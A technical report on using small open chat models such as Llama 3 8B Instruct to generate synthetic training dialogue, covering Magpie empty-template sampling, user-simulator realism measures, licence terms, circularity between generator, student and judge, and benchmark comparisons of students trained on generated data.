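# Using a small open chat model to write training dialogue: quality, inherited bias and circularity

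## How a small chat model is made to write training dialogue

Synthetic dialogue is conversation that a language model writes, often both the user's side and the assistant's, for use as training data. Developers use it because human conversation is slow and expensive to collect, and because companies that publish a chat model rarely publish the conversations used to train it. The model that writes the text is the generator, and the model that learns from it is the student. Many researchers pick a generator small enough to run on their own machines. Llama 3 8B Instruct has been a common choice since Meta released it in April 2024. The "8B" stands for its 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, which fit on a single graphics processor.

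A model trained on generated dialogue, called the student, may copy the generator's habits along with its useful behaviour. Evaluators may also rely on a judge, a language model that scores replies in place of a human, and the judge may have the same habits. Where either problem can arise depends on how the dialogue is generated.

### Base models, instruct models and templates

Developers build a chat model in two stages, known as pre-training and post-training (*Large Language Models Post-training*, a 2025 survey). Pre-training on an enormous body of text produces a base model, which only continues the text it receives. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may produce five more questions, since both are plausible continuations. Post-training turns the base model into an instruct model, or chat model, which answers requests as an assistant. Meta published both base and instruct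 versions of Llama 3. Meta reports that pre-training covered more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and that post-training used public instruction datasets and over 10 million human-annotated examples.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference tuning are the two post-training methods relevant here. SFT trains the student on a conversation by raising the probability of each token in the assistant's reply. Developers often "mask" the user's words, so that they serve as context but the student isn't trained to produce them. Preference tuning, usually done with direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs two replies to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. It makes the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one, and uses a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference to limit how far the student drifts from it.

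The model receives a conversation as one long string, in which fixed markers, called the chat template, show where each turn begins and ends. In Llama 3's template, a user turn opens with a header made of a start-of-header marker, the word "user" and an end-of-header marker. After the user's words come an end-of-turn marker and a second header, with "assistant" in place of "user". *MAGPIE* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) calls the part before the user's words the pre-query template and the part after them the post-query template. The model always continues the string, and whether it writes as the user or as the assistant depends mostly on which header came last.

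### Three ways to obtain a conversation

The simplest method is to ask for the whole conversation at once. The developer describes a topic or supplies a few examples, and the model writes both speakers' lines. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026), a study of counselling dialogues, describes a set-up in which a single call returns every message with timestamps and metadata, and the program retries if the call fails. The length depends only on the prompt and on where the model stops. This method takes little compute and is easy to run. But the model writes both speakers from the same prompt, so it already has any instruction about how the conversation should end when it writes the client's first line.

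Two copies of a model can instead talk to each other, each with its own instructions, while a program passes the messages between them. The same counselling study also used this method. One copy played a person in crisis who was slow to open up, distrusted unasked-for advice and wrote as people do in text messages. The other played a counsellor trained in active listening. The program ended the conversation when it detected a farewell or after 150 turns, whichever came first. The two speakers can also be different models. In *DialogueForge*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) kept OpenAI's GPT-4o mini as the assistant and tried eight models as the user, including Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. Each conversation began from the opening of a real one and was limited to 6 or 12 turns, and both models received the full history at every turn.

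Post-training teaches an instruct model to write assistant turns, so getting it to write the user's turns is awkward. The usual tool is a system prompt, a standing instruction at the top of the conversation, often with a persona in it. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), the model receives a persona and a sample conversation as a style guide, and writes only the first human turn, on a new topic. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) goes further by training separate user models on the human side of real conversations, with a special token that lets the user model end the exchange.

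*TurnWise* (2026) generates the later user turns from one seed prompt, without a live exchange. It writes each turn independently of the others, as a paraphrase (for a user who disliked the first answer) or a related question (for a user who is exploring). This avoids the work of simulating a user and the tendency of long simulated conversations to wander, but the user turns cannot respond to anything the assistant has just said. The baseline was self-talk, in which follow-ups amend an instruction, ask for clarification or build on the last answer.

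The last of the three methods needs no instructions to the generator at all.

### Magpie: sampling from an empty template

Meta released its model but kept private the post-training conversations the model had learned from, so Xu and colleagues developed Magpie, a method for getting conversations out of the model.

1. The program sends Llama 3 8B Instruct a string that holds only the header of a user turn. There is no topic, no example and no request.
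2. The model continues the string. In post-training, a user's request came after that header, so the likeliest continuation is a user's request. The program stops when the model produces a token that marks the end.
3. The program places this question in an ordinary prompt: user header, question, end-of-turn marker, assistant header. The model continues again, and this time the continuation is an answer.
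4. The program stores the pair and begins again with the same empty header.

The questions that Xu and colleagues print come from the larger Llama 3 70B Instruct. They include "How do you handle stress and overwhelm?" and a request to explain the word "sdrawkcaB".

Since the input is identical every time, all the variety has to come from random sampling. For the 8B model's questions, the team used twelve combinations of two settings: temperature, which controls how readily the model picks less likely tokens, and top-p, which excludes the least likely ones. Higher values made the questions more varied and harder but somewhat lowered their rated quality. For the answers, the team always took the most likely token, reasoning that it was the one most likely to come from the model's training data.

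This works even on models whose developers masked the user's words in post-training, which is a little surprising because such models were never directly trained to write those words. Xu and colleagues, who report the result, suggest that the model retains an implicit memory of the questions it saw, but they leave the matter open. Whatever the explanation, the questions are a sample of what one company's post-training made probable, which can differ from what people ask.

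A system prompt can steer the method towards mathematics, code or another language. Xu and colleagues advise against using one for general use, because the questions generated with a generic system prompt were easier and, by the model's own ratings, worse.

To extend a conversation, the program appends a new user header after the first answer, and the model writes a follow-up question. Xu and colleagues observed that the model "may occasionally forget its role as the user", and that the 8B model did so more than the 70B. Presumably it carries on as the assistant, whose text fills most of the string by then. To fix this, they added a system prompt telling the assistant to expect a user who will ask an initial question and then related ones, which makes a follow-up question a more natural continuation. The multi-turn set they built with the 8B model holds 300,000 conversations of two exchanges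 each. The model writes only one follow-up question in each conversation, so the set is weak evidence of how well an 8B model would keep to the user's role over ten exchanges.

### Why choose an 8B model

Cost is the main reason to use a small model. Magpie, by Xu and colleagues, reports its running times. On a server with four A100 processors, Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote 3 million questions in 1.55 hours and the answers in another 50. At the paper's price for a rented server, that came to $0.12 per 1,000 conversations, or about $360 for the whole set. Llama 3 70B Instruct took 153.5 hours on the same machine to write 1 million conversations, at $1.10 per 1,000, roughly nine times as much per conversation. Models trained on 300,000 unfiltered conversations scored about the same on a standard chat benchmark whether the 8B or the 70B model had written them.

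Control is another reason to use a downloaded model. Magpie requires a prompt that stops partway through the chat template, which isn't possible with a commercial chat service that adds the template itself. A downloaded model also doesn't change, so another team can repeat the experiment later with the same generator. The text stays private too. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the company cannot see what goes into or comes out of a model that a user has downloaded. For work on counselling or medical conversations, privacy may matter more than price.

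Some experiments need a small generator because the student model is small and researchers want it to learn from text it would be likely to write itself. This reason is common in alignment research.

### Uses in alignment research

Alignment researchers have used small generators to give a model a particular character, to make preference pairs without human raters, and to train models to keep up with a user who revises a request halfway through. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the first of these uses in full, with code and data. The team wanted to reproduce openly what companies do privately to shape an assistant's personality. They trained three student models, the instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, towards each of eleven personas, including "loving", "sarcastic" and a deliberately malicious one.

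For each persona, the team wrote about ten statements in the first person. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of prompts with those statements in its instructions. Its answers became the chosen replies for DPO, and the student's own answers, written without those statements, became the rejected ones. After DPO, the student wrote 10,000 reflections on itself, a thousand for each of ten prompts, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography. It also generated 2,000 ten-turn conversations between two copies of itself, with a system prompt that described the user as "an identical AI system". The researchers removed the system prompts and ran SFT on all 12,000 transcripts, so that the student would learn to show the character without being instructed to.

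Maiya and colleagues cite earlier work in which traits carried over between models descended from the same pre-trained model, even through text that seemed unrelated to the trait. They wanted this effect, so they had the student write its own data. They also found that the prose of the self-conversations was far more varied than that of the reflections. They attribute milder model collapse to this variety. Model collapse is the loss of quality or variety that can follow when models train on model output.

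Llama 3 8B Instruct is now an old model, and recent papers mostly use its successors. *Dataset Signatures* (October 2026) used Qwen3.5-9B, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, to write the assistant's turns. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, from the same month, covers Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B. A few papers are a small sample, but they are consistent with Alibaba's Qwen models having taken over much of the role, while Llama 3.1 8B remains in use more than two years after its release.

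### What the licences allow

The choice of student depended partly on licensing, because Meta attached conditions to the text its models produce. Under the Llama 3 licence of 18 April 2024, users may not use the model or its output to improve any other large language model, "excluding Meta Llama 3 or derivative works thereof". A developer could therefore use conversations from Llama 3 8B Instruct to train Llama 3 or a model built from it, but no other large language model.

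Meta dropped that clause three months later. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) lists its removal among the main changes, and the licence text confirms this. The page for Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* now includes synthetic data generation and distillation (training one model on another's output) among the intended uses. In exchange, Meta widened a naming rule. Under the Llama 3 licence, developers who used the model or its documentation to build and distribute another model had to begin that model's name with "Llama 3". From Llama 3.1 onwards, the rule also covers models built using Llama's outputs, and the required word is "Llama". Meta's FAQ gives the example of a developer who trains an unrelated model on a dataset from Llama 3.1 405B and must call it "Llama Xxxx" on release.

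The older terms still apply to Llama 3. Meta states in its FAQ that Llama 3 output may not be used to train another AI model, "LLM or otherwise". This is broader than the clause in the licence, which covers only large language models.

For three months, the licence terms pushed anyone who used Llama 3 as a generator towards a student from the same family, and for that model they still do. It is hard to tell how strong this pressure was in practice. Xu and colleagues used the Llama 3 8B base model for their main comparisons, but they also had a scientific reason, since it let them compare their students with Meta's own instruct model. They also trained three small Qwen base models on text from Llama 3 70B Instruct. The licence was probably one of several pressures that favoured related students, alongside convenience and the wish for a clean comparison. As a result, many of the published results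 come from generators and students in the same family.

### Three forms of circularity

In this report, circularity refers to three situations in which a model's output is fed back to that model or a related one.

In the first case, the student is related to the generator, closely or loosely. In the work of Maiya and colleagues, the two are the same model. In Magpie's 8B experiments, the student is the base model from which Meta made the generator. When Llama 3 70B Instruct writes for a Llama 3 8B student, Meta made both models with the same recipe, but in separate pre-training runs, and it gives different cut-off dates for their data. The results of experiments on the passing of traits depend on this difference.

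Circularity also arises when training on model output is repeated, so that the model trained in one round generates the data for the next. These rounds are hard to count because a developer's first generator may already have learned from model output, as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has. Meta lists over 10 million human-annotated examples in the post-training data for Llama 3, but over 25 million synthetic examples for Llama 3.1.

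The last case is a judge that is related to the generator. If the judge selects the training data, as when Xu and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct rate the questions it had written, its preferences affect what the student learns. If it scores the trained student, its preferences affect the reported result, and the student may look better than it is. The character-training study has a mild form of this second problem, because GLM 4.5 Air wrote the chosen replies and later judged the trained models' personas. It had to name which of two traits a reply displayed, which probably leaves less room for favouritism than a quality score would.

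In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B Instruct invent user questions from short persona descriptions, write two replies to each, and decide which reply was better. They then trained the model on its own verdicts, using a method related to DPO. They did the same with Google's Gemma 2 9B and also tested running the loop more than once. They used other models, GPT-4 models and Qwen2-72B-Instruct, only to judge the final chat benchmarks.

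## Comparing generated dialogue with human conversation

Researchers can check generated dialogue against real conversation before they train a student model on it. Most studies that do this look at the user turns, since an instruct model has learned to write the assistant turns. A model that writes user turns is called a user simulator. The real conversations usually come from WildChat, a public collection of about a million exchanges between people and OpenAI's ChatGPT.

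### Six measures of an imitation user

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, prompted Llama 3 8B Instruct and other chat models to play the user. Each model received an "intent", a short summary by GPT-4o of what a real person had wanted from a real conversation. The prompt told the model to spread its request over several turns, to be brief and to make the occasional typo. The team tried several prompts and kept the best, so a careless prompt probably doesn't explain the low scores. They measured six things:

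- First-turn variety compares the words in 2,000 opening messages. A higher score means that the messages have fewer words in common.
- Overlap with the intent is the percentage of words, leaving out common ones such as "the", that the user turns share with the summary. A high figure means that the model copies out its instructions.
- Ending the conversation is scored with F1, which combines two rates: how many of the model's endings fall where the real person stopped, and how many of the real endings the model finds.
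- Naturalness is the average likelihood of human authorship that Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, assigns to the opening messages.
- Role adherence comes from a staged exchange. The user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant admits that it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. A simulator that supplies an answer has slipped into the assistant's role.
- Intent adherence comes from a similar exchange, in which the assistant can't answer and proposes a different topic. The simulator passes if it sticks to its question, with GPT-4o as the judge.

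The results below include UserLM-8b, which the team trained to write user turns. The human figures come from PRISM, a separate set of 8,011 conversations between people and chatbots.

| Measure | Llama 3 8B Instruct | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-turn variety | 81.3 | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Overlap with the intent (lower is better) | 24.0% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Ending the conversation (F1) | 3.5 | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
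| Naturalness | 0.2 | 3.3 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Role adherence | 63.3 | 38.9 | 94.0 | – |
| Intent adherence | 78.1 | 71.0 | 94.7 | – |

Llama 3 8B Instruct almost never ended a conversation where a person would have, and Pangram classified practically all of its opening messages as machine-written. Some of these measures are harder to interpret than others. A simulator could get a very low overlap by ignoring its intent. Pangram mostly learned to detect assistants' prose, so a high score shows only that a message doesn't read like an assistant's, not that a person would have sent it. The two adherence tests have no human figures, and real people sometimes answer their own question or accept a change of topic, so 100 may not be the right target.

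### Why a better assistant can be a worse imitation user

GPT-4o is a much stronger assistant than Llama 3 8B Instruct, yet it did worse on four of the six measures. GPT-4o mini kept to the user's role twice as often as GPT-4o. Llama 3 8B Instruct clearly beat the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 only on intent adherence. It copied more from the intent and left the user's role more often than the smaller model.

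Naous and colleagues attribute this to post-training, which rewards complete, well-organised and cooperative text, whereas people who type to a chatbot save effort, leave things out, insist on what they came for, and stop without saying goodbye. The role-adherence test shows this conflict because post-training teaches models to answer questions on request, and a one-paragraph instruction to act as a user doesn't reliably override that.

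To train UserLM-8b from the Llama 3 8B base model, the team removed near-duplicates from WildChat, kept 343,951 conversations, and swapped the roles. The model learned to predict each user turn from the intent and the conversation so far, and to produce an end marker where the person had stopped. A second version, trained the same way from the instruct model, was slightly better at sticking to its role and intent, but its naturalness score was only 56.5, with an overlap of 8.9%. Training on hundreds of thousands of real conversations therefore did not fully remove the assistant's manner that the instruct model had acquired in post-training.

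The base model is only a better starting point, though. Without further training it is a poor imitation user too, as its perplexity shows. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text of $N$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

A perplexity of 7 means that predicting each token is, on average, about as hard as guessing among seven equally likely tokens. On the human turns in PRISM, with the intent supplied, perplexity was 40.9 for the untrained base model, 36.3 for Llama 3 8B Instruct and 7.4 for UserLM-8b.

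Raw output from UserLM-8b was not good enough for the team's own simulation experiment, so they had to block certain opening words, stop the model from ending conversations, discard verbatim repetitions, and reject any message under 3 or over 25 words. With those filters, UserLM-8b played a user asking GPT-4o for help with maths and coding problems, and GPT-4o solved 57.4% of them. When GPT-4o also played the user, it solved 74.6%.

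Naous and colleagues take the lower number as the more realistic estimate of how well GPT-4o performs with people. I think their breakdown supports this only in part. All the information in the maths problems was necessary, but UserLM-8b's messages included only 76.5% of it, compared with 97.1% when GPT-4o simulated the user. With UserLM-8b as the user instead of GPT-4o, GPT-4o's score as the assistant fell from 85% to 46% on maths. On coding, where the two simulators included about the same amount of information, it fell from 70% to 63%. Much of the drop may therefore have occurred because UserLM-8b didn't fully state the problems. Real users also omit information, but the experiment had no human participants, so it didn't measure how often they do.

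### Questions from an empty template

All of these results come from models instructed to play a user. Empty-template sampling gives the generator no instructions, so it has no assigned intent to copy or abandon, and some of the faults cannot arise. Nobody seems to have applied the remaining measures to questions generated this way, and the evidence about those questions is indirect.

In *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), researchers repeatedly prompted OLMo 2, whose post-training data is public, with only the opening markers of its chat template. They then searched that data for the closest match to each output. The outputs consistently resembled the post-training data. If Llama 3 behaves the same way, the questions it generates are about as human as the prompts in Meta's private post-training data, and outsiders can't check how many of those a person wrote.

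Xu and colleagues report that the Magpie conversations generated by Llama 3 8B Instruct average 426 tokens per exchange, with a standard deviation of 217. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between people and various chatbots, the average is 260 and the standard deviation 347. The exchanges that people started are shorter on average and vary much more in length. This comparison is rough, though, because the counts include the answers, which models wrote in both datasets.

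For later user turns, *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) put a bare user header after the assistant's answer and had 11 models, from 0.8 to 397 billion parameters, continue from there. The quality of the follow-ups did not track the models' accuracy on tasks. Skill as an assistant is therefore a poor guide to skill as a user even without a role-play prompt, which agrees with the role-play results.

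### Predicting one person or matching a population

An imitation user can behave like users in general even if it fails to write what a particular person wrote next. Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Real or Robotic?*, tested the harder task of matching a particular person's message. They gave nine models the first exchange of a WildChat conversation and asked for the user's next message. Running each model with 46 prompts on 2,000 conversations produced 828,000 messages. They then measured how well the generated messages correlated with the real ones on each of 21 properties of wording, syntax, meaning and style.

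The correlations were low, and lowest for syntax. The choice of prompt mattered more than the choice of model. Generated messages matched better when the person's opening already resembled a model's prose. Twelve people who attempted the same task beat the models on syntax but did no better on wording, meaning or style, so much of the low correlation must reflect how hard it is for anyone to guess a stranger's next message.

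Llama 3.1 8B failed more clearly at ending conversations. It continued 98.6% of the time, more than any other model, although most WildChat conversations end within three turns. All nine models predicted endings less accurately than chance, while the human participants did better than chance. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) found the same tendency in whole conversations. Real conversations averaged 4.3 turns, while most prompted simulators averaged between 6.5 and 8.6. An explicit length constraint reduced the average to 4.5. A simulator with plain fine-tuning on real conversations stopped too early, averaging 3.6 turns. A developer can therefore correct the average length quite easily, but individual conversations may still end without a sensible reason.

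Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared populations. They took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, gave each user's goal to a simulator, and let it talk to a fixed assistant. Another model then described each user's behaviour, including how they made requests, gave background and reacted to answers. The team turned the descriptions into vectors and sorted them into 500 clusters. If $P(c)$ is the share of real users in cluster $c$ and $Q(c)$ the share of simulated ones, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is

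$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c Q(c)\log\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

It is zero when the two populations behave identically, and it rises both when simulators miss real behaviours and when they invent new ones.

| User simulator | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| A second group of real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.423 | 0.608 |
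| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.454 | 0.582 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.402 | 0.597 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |

The small models of 2026 are hardly closer to real users than Llama 3.1 8B, which was closer than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. UserLM-8b does better, but Mehri and colleagues warn that its training data overlap with the test conversations. When simulating users in coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced too many greetings, thanks and compliments, and too few terse commands. Mixing simulators with different tendencies helped. Choosing at random between Gemma 4 31B and UserLM-8b for each coding conversation gave 0.270, lower than either alone.

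Part of the measured gap may come from the difference in assistants. The real users talked to ChatGPT and the simulated ones to a Qwen model, while the baseline compares ChatGPT users with other ChatGPT users. This is very unlikely to explain a fifteenfold difference, but it makes the exact numbers somewhat uncertain.

The wordiness also appears outside chatbot conversations. *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to replace a project manager's turns in recorded meetings. The model's turns averaged 38.5 words, compared with 23.5 for the humans, and contained fewer hedging and empathy words. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 shortened them by only about three words. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that model-written assistant replies were about three times as long as human-written ones.

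### Whether a reader can tell

Other studies ask people or models to identify generated dialogue. In *DialogueForge*, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether the user in a conversation seemed to be an AI. When Llama 3.1 8B played the user, 72.6% of conversations passed as human at six turns, but 26.9% did at twelve. Fine-tuning on conversations from a different dataset raised the twelve-turn figure to 60.8%, so the decline in longer conversations can be at least partly reversed.

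GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed the same test more than 90% of the time at six turns, slightly more often than real conversations did, which makes the judge's standard for human-sounding dialogue questionable. When GPT-4o could see a real conversation next to the generated one, Llama 3.1 8B's rate at six turns dropped from 72.6% to 20.6%.

Human readers can also mistake simulated users for real ones. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators compared pairs of coding sessions and tried to pick the one with the real user. They chose the simulated user in 46% of 312 judgements, with a confidence interval that includes 50%. However, Mehri and colleagues trained a simple classifier on their behaviour descriptions, and it separated real from simulated users with at least 90.9% accuracy for every simulator they tried. The studies used different simulators and tasks, but their results are compatible,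 because a single conversation may look plausible even when thousands of them share a pattern that no real population has. That pattern matters more for training data, because the student model learns from all the conversations.

A simulator with unrealistic habits may still be useful for ranking assistants. *SimulatorArena* (2025) collected 909 human-rated conversations on maths tutoring and document writing. It found a rank correlation of about 0.7 between the human ratings and those from simulators with detailed user profiles.

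### DiaSynth and automatic quality scores

Suresh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *DiaSynth*, wanted dialogues between two people, such as a doctor and a patient, for subjects where real transcripts are scarce. Their pipeline narrows the subject before it writes anything:

1. The developer supplies broad topics, and the model divides each into subtopics. "Healthcare" might yield medical diagnostics or discussions of mental health. The program removes near-duplicates.
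2. For each subtopic, the model invents personas who would plausibly discuss it.
3. The program pairs the personas. For each pair, the model reasons about the setting, the speakers' emotions and their familiarity, and then writes the whole dialogue. A few real dialogues serve as examples of the format.

With $n$ topics, $m$ subtopics per topic and $p$ personas per subtopic, this allows $n \times m \times p(p-1)/2$ dialogues. The experiments used 16 topics, 6 subtopics and 6 personas, which allowed 1,440 dialogues, and produced between 1,035 and 1,410 per dataset. But personas don't guarantee as much variety as human writing. *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (2025) found that prompts a model wrote from personas were less diverse than human-written ones on every measure it used.

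Suresh and colleagues used three automatic metrics to compare dialogue from several generators, including GPT-4o and a version of Llama 3 compressed to 8 bits per parameter. Whether GPT-4o or Llama 3 scored higher depended on the metric.

FED appends favourable and unfavourable remarks to a dialogue and compares the probabilities a language model assigns to them. Llama 3 scored slightly higher than GPT-4o on coherence when the examples came from DialogSum, a fairly formal dataset (0.968 against 0.953), and slightly lower when they came from the more casual SAMSum (0.983 against 0.994). These scores depend on one model's predictions of what people say after a good conversation.

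GPTScore measures the probability that a model answers "yes" to a question such as whether the dialogue is coherent. Llama 3 scored highest on all ten criteria with both sets of examples. But no score exceeded 0.07 out of 1, so the evaluator would nearly always have answered "no", and differences this small could easily depend on the wording of the question.

G-Eval scores text from 1 to 3 by averaging the possible marks, weighted by their probabilities. GPT-4o scored highest every time, by margins such as 3.000 to 2.999. The scale can identify a weak generator (Phi-3 scored around 2.5), but good generators score too close to the maximum to be ranked. The team scored no human dialogues on any of the three metrics, so the results also can't show how close the generated text is to real conversation.

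A practical test is more informative. The team trained four small summarisation models on the generated dialogues, with summaries by the same generator, and tested them on real ones. They compared the results with those of models trained on an equal amount of real, in-domain data. With Llama 3 as the generator, the models reached 90.5% of the in-domain performance on average. That average combines three metrics which behave very differently:

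- ROUGE-L measures how much of the word sequence a summary shares with a human-written one. By this measure, the published scores work out at about 67% of in-domain performance.
- BERTScore compares meaning, using a language model's internal representations, and gives about 87%.
- QAGS generates questions from the summary and checks whether the source dialogue gives the same answers. It gives about 117%.

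Copied text scores well on QAGS. Some models got their highest QAGS scores before any fine-tuning, and Suresh and colleagues found that these models were extracting sentences from the dialogue instead of summarising it. Without QAGS, the average falls to 77.1%. That figure is also biased, because ROUGE-L gives an accurate summary a lower score if its style differs from the human reference. The true value of the data probably lies between the two averages. Both measure its value for summarising dialogue, which is a less demanding use than teaching a model to converse.

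### Do more realistic users train better assistants?

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether a user simulator's realism affects the assistant trained with it. They used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant. The assistant talked to a simulator, judges scored the conversation, and training strengthened the behaviour that scored well. The runs differed only in the simulator, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that was either prompted to play a user or fine-tuned on the user turns of WildChat.

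Afterwards, 283 people worked on a writing task with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6% of comparisons against the original, untrained assistant, not a detectable improvement. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% against the original and 57.3% against the one trained with the role-playing simulator.

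WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users, checks each answer against a list of requirements. The original assistant satisfied 51.1% of them, and training with the basic role-playing simulator raised this to 53.6%. Taking the opening message from a real conversation brought it to 56.6%, adding personas to 57.7%, and using the fine-tuned simulator to 61.5%. The benefit was largest in creative writing and role play, and not significant in maths or coding. WildBench also draws on WildChat, so it may favour the fine-tuned simulator somewhat, which makes the agreement with the human study important.

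Using a larger role-playing simulator brought no significant gain, but enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the WildBench figure from 60.7% to 64.8%. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) also found no consistent advantage in training an agent with a prompted simulator of 120 billion parameters rather than 20 billion, though it ran each version only once.

Suh and colleagues also tested each assistant with simulators that had not been used to train it. With the basic role-play simulator as the user, the assistant trained with it scored 88.5 out of 100, and the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7. With the fine-tuned simulator as the user, they scored 72.9 and 82.5, respectively. A developer who tested only with the role-play simulator would have missed this difference.

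Later work has found smaller benefits. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, trained Gemma 3 simulators to write a private assessment of the assistant's last answer before each user turn. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 0.76 on a measure of statistical similarity to human text, up from 0.59 with prompting. The assistants trained with these simulators improved much less. They scored 41.1% on WildBench, against 39.8% with the prompted simulator and the same external judge, and the spreads across repeated runs overlapped. Using the simulator's own ratings as the reward gave 41.4% and more than halved the computation, which may be the more useful result. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that training on 13 categories of realistic behaviour improved its simulator on three tests of simulation quality, but the WildBench results suggest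 that an assistant trained with a better simulator may not improve in proportion.

The gap may be small partly because the Gemma experiments began every conversation with a real person's opening message. In Suh and colleagues' work, that step alone recovered more than a third of the WildBench difference between basic role play and the fine-tuned simulator. It requires a collection of real first messages but no training. However, these experiments all used live conversations with a simulator, and a student model that learns from a fixed set of generated dialogues may respond differently.

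## Training students on text from different generators

Other experiments use a fixed set of conversations. Researchers train copies of one base model on different datasets, or on text from different generators, and compare the resulting students. Most of these experiments use two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval 2 contains 805 requests based on real use. For each one, a GPT-4 model compares the student's answer with GPT-4 Turbo's, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the student wins. Such judges tend to prefer long answers, so researchers usually report a length-controlled win rate to correct for this. Arena-Hard works the same way but uses 500 harder requests and an older GPT-4 as the opponent. Its scores here have no length correction. Both benchmarks consist of single requests, so they don't measure how a student behaves over a long conversation.

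### Magpie against other datasets

In their Magpie experiments, Xu and colleagues trained the Llama 3 8B base model by SFT on conversations that Llama 3 8B Instruct had generated from an empty template. They trained other copies on eight public datasets. They also used Llama 3 8B Instruct to generate a dataset with Self-Instruct, an older method in which a model sees a few seed tasks and writes more like them. The table includes GSM8K, a test of school-level maths.

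| Training data for the Llama 3 8B base model | Conversations | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct, written by Llama 3 8B Instruct | 100,000 | 7.2% | 4.0% | – |
| WildChat | 652,000 | 14.6% | 8.7% | 48.8% |
| OpenHermes 2.5, a mixture of public datasets | 1 million | 12.9% | 8.2% | 67.0% |
| Magpie, written by Llama 3 8B Instruct, filtered | 300,000 | 22.7% | 14.9% | 52.2% |
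| Magpie, written by Llama 3 70B Instruct, filtered | 300,000 | 25.1% | 18.9% | 47.9% |
| Meta's own post-training (Llama 3 8B Instruct) | over 10 million | 22.9% | 20.6% | 71.7% |

Dataset size explains little of the difference in scores. Students trained on 100,000 conversations scored 20.2% on AlpacaEval with Magpie data and 7.2% with Self-Instruct data. Increasing the unfiltered Magpie set from 300,000 to 3 million conversations raised the score only from 22.0% to 23.0%, which is within the benchmark's margin of error. GenQA, another synthetic dataset, has 6.5 million conversations, and a student trained on it scored 9.1%.

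The Self-Instruct comparison is the cleanest because the generator, the student and (in the 100,000 version) the amount of data are the same. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to the seed tasks, since most of the generated tasks followed their patterns and the set lacked variety. WildChat is harder to compare with Magpie because its questions come from people and its answers from ChatGPT, so its lower score doesn't show that generated questions are better than human ones. The score may be lower simply because the answers were shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's. The length correction raised the WildChat student's win rate from 10.6% to 14.6% and lowered the Magpie student's from 24.0% to 22.7%.

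Filtering the 8B model's text made little difference to the student's scores. The filter removed duplicates, easy questions and questions that the model had rated below "good", then kept the conversations with the longest answers. A student trained on the filtered text scored 0.7 points higher on AlpacaEval and 0.9 points lower on Arena-Hard than one trained on 300,000 unfiltered conversations. A similar filter helped more with the 70B model's text, raising the scores by 3.4 and 3.0 points respectively. The two models' unfiltered text was about equally useful, but the larger model's text contained more good material to select.

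The Magpie student (22.7%) nearly matched Meta's instruct model (22.9%), which was trained on more than 10 million examples. This is less surprising given that the instruct model generated the student's training data, so a student that imitated it perfectly would get the same score. Three hundred thousand conversations were apparently enough to copy how the model answers ordinary requests, but not everything it can do, since the student scored lower on Arena-Hard and GSM8K.

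Xu and colleagues attribute the weak maths to the small share of reasoning questions in the data. An empty template mostly yields requests for information, and the 70B model's set also has few reasoning questions. When they added 150,000 questions on maths, code and reasoning to the 70B model's set, the student's GSM8K score rose from 47.9% to 63.1%, still well below Meta's 71.7%.

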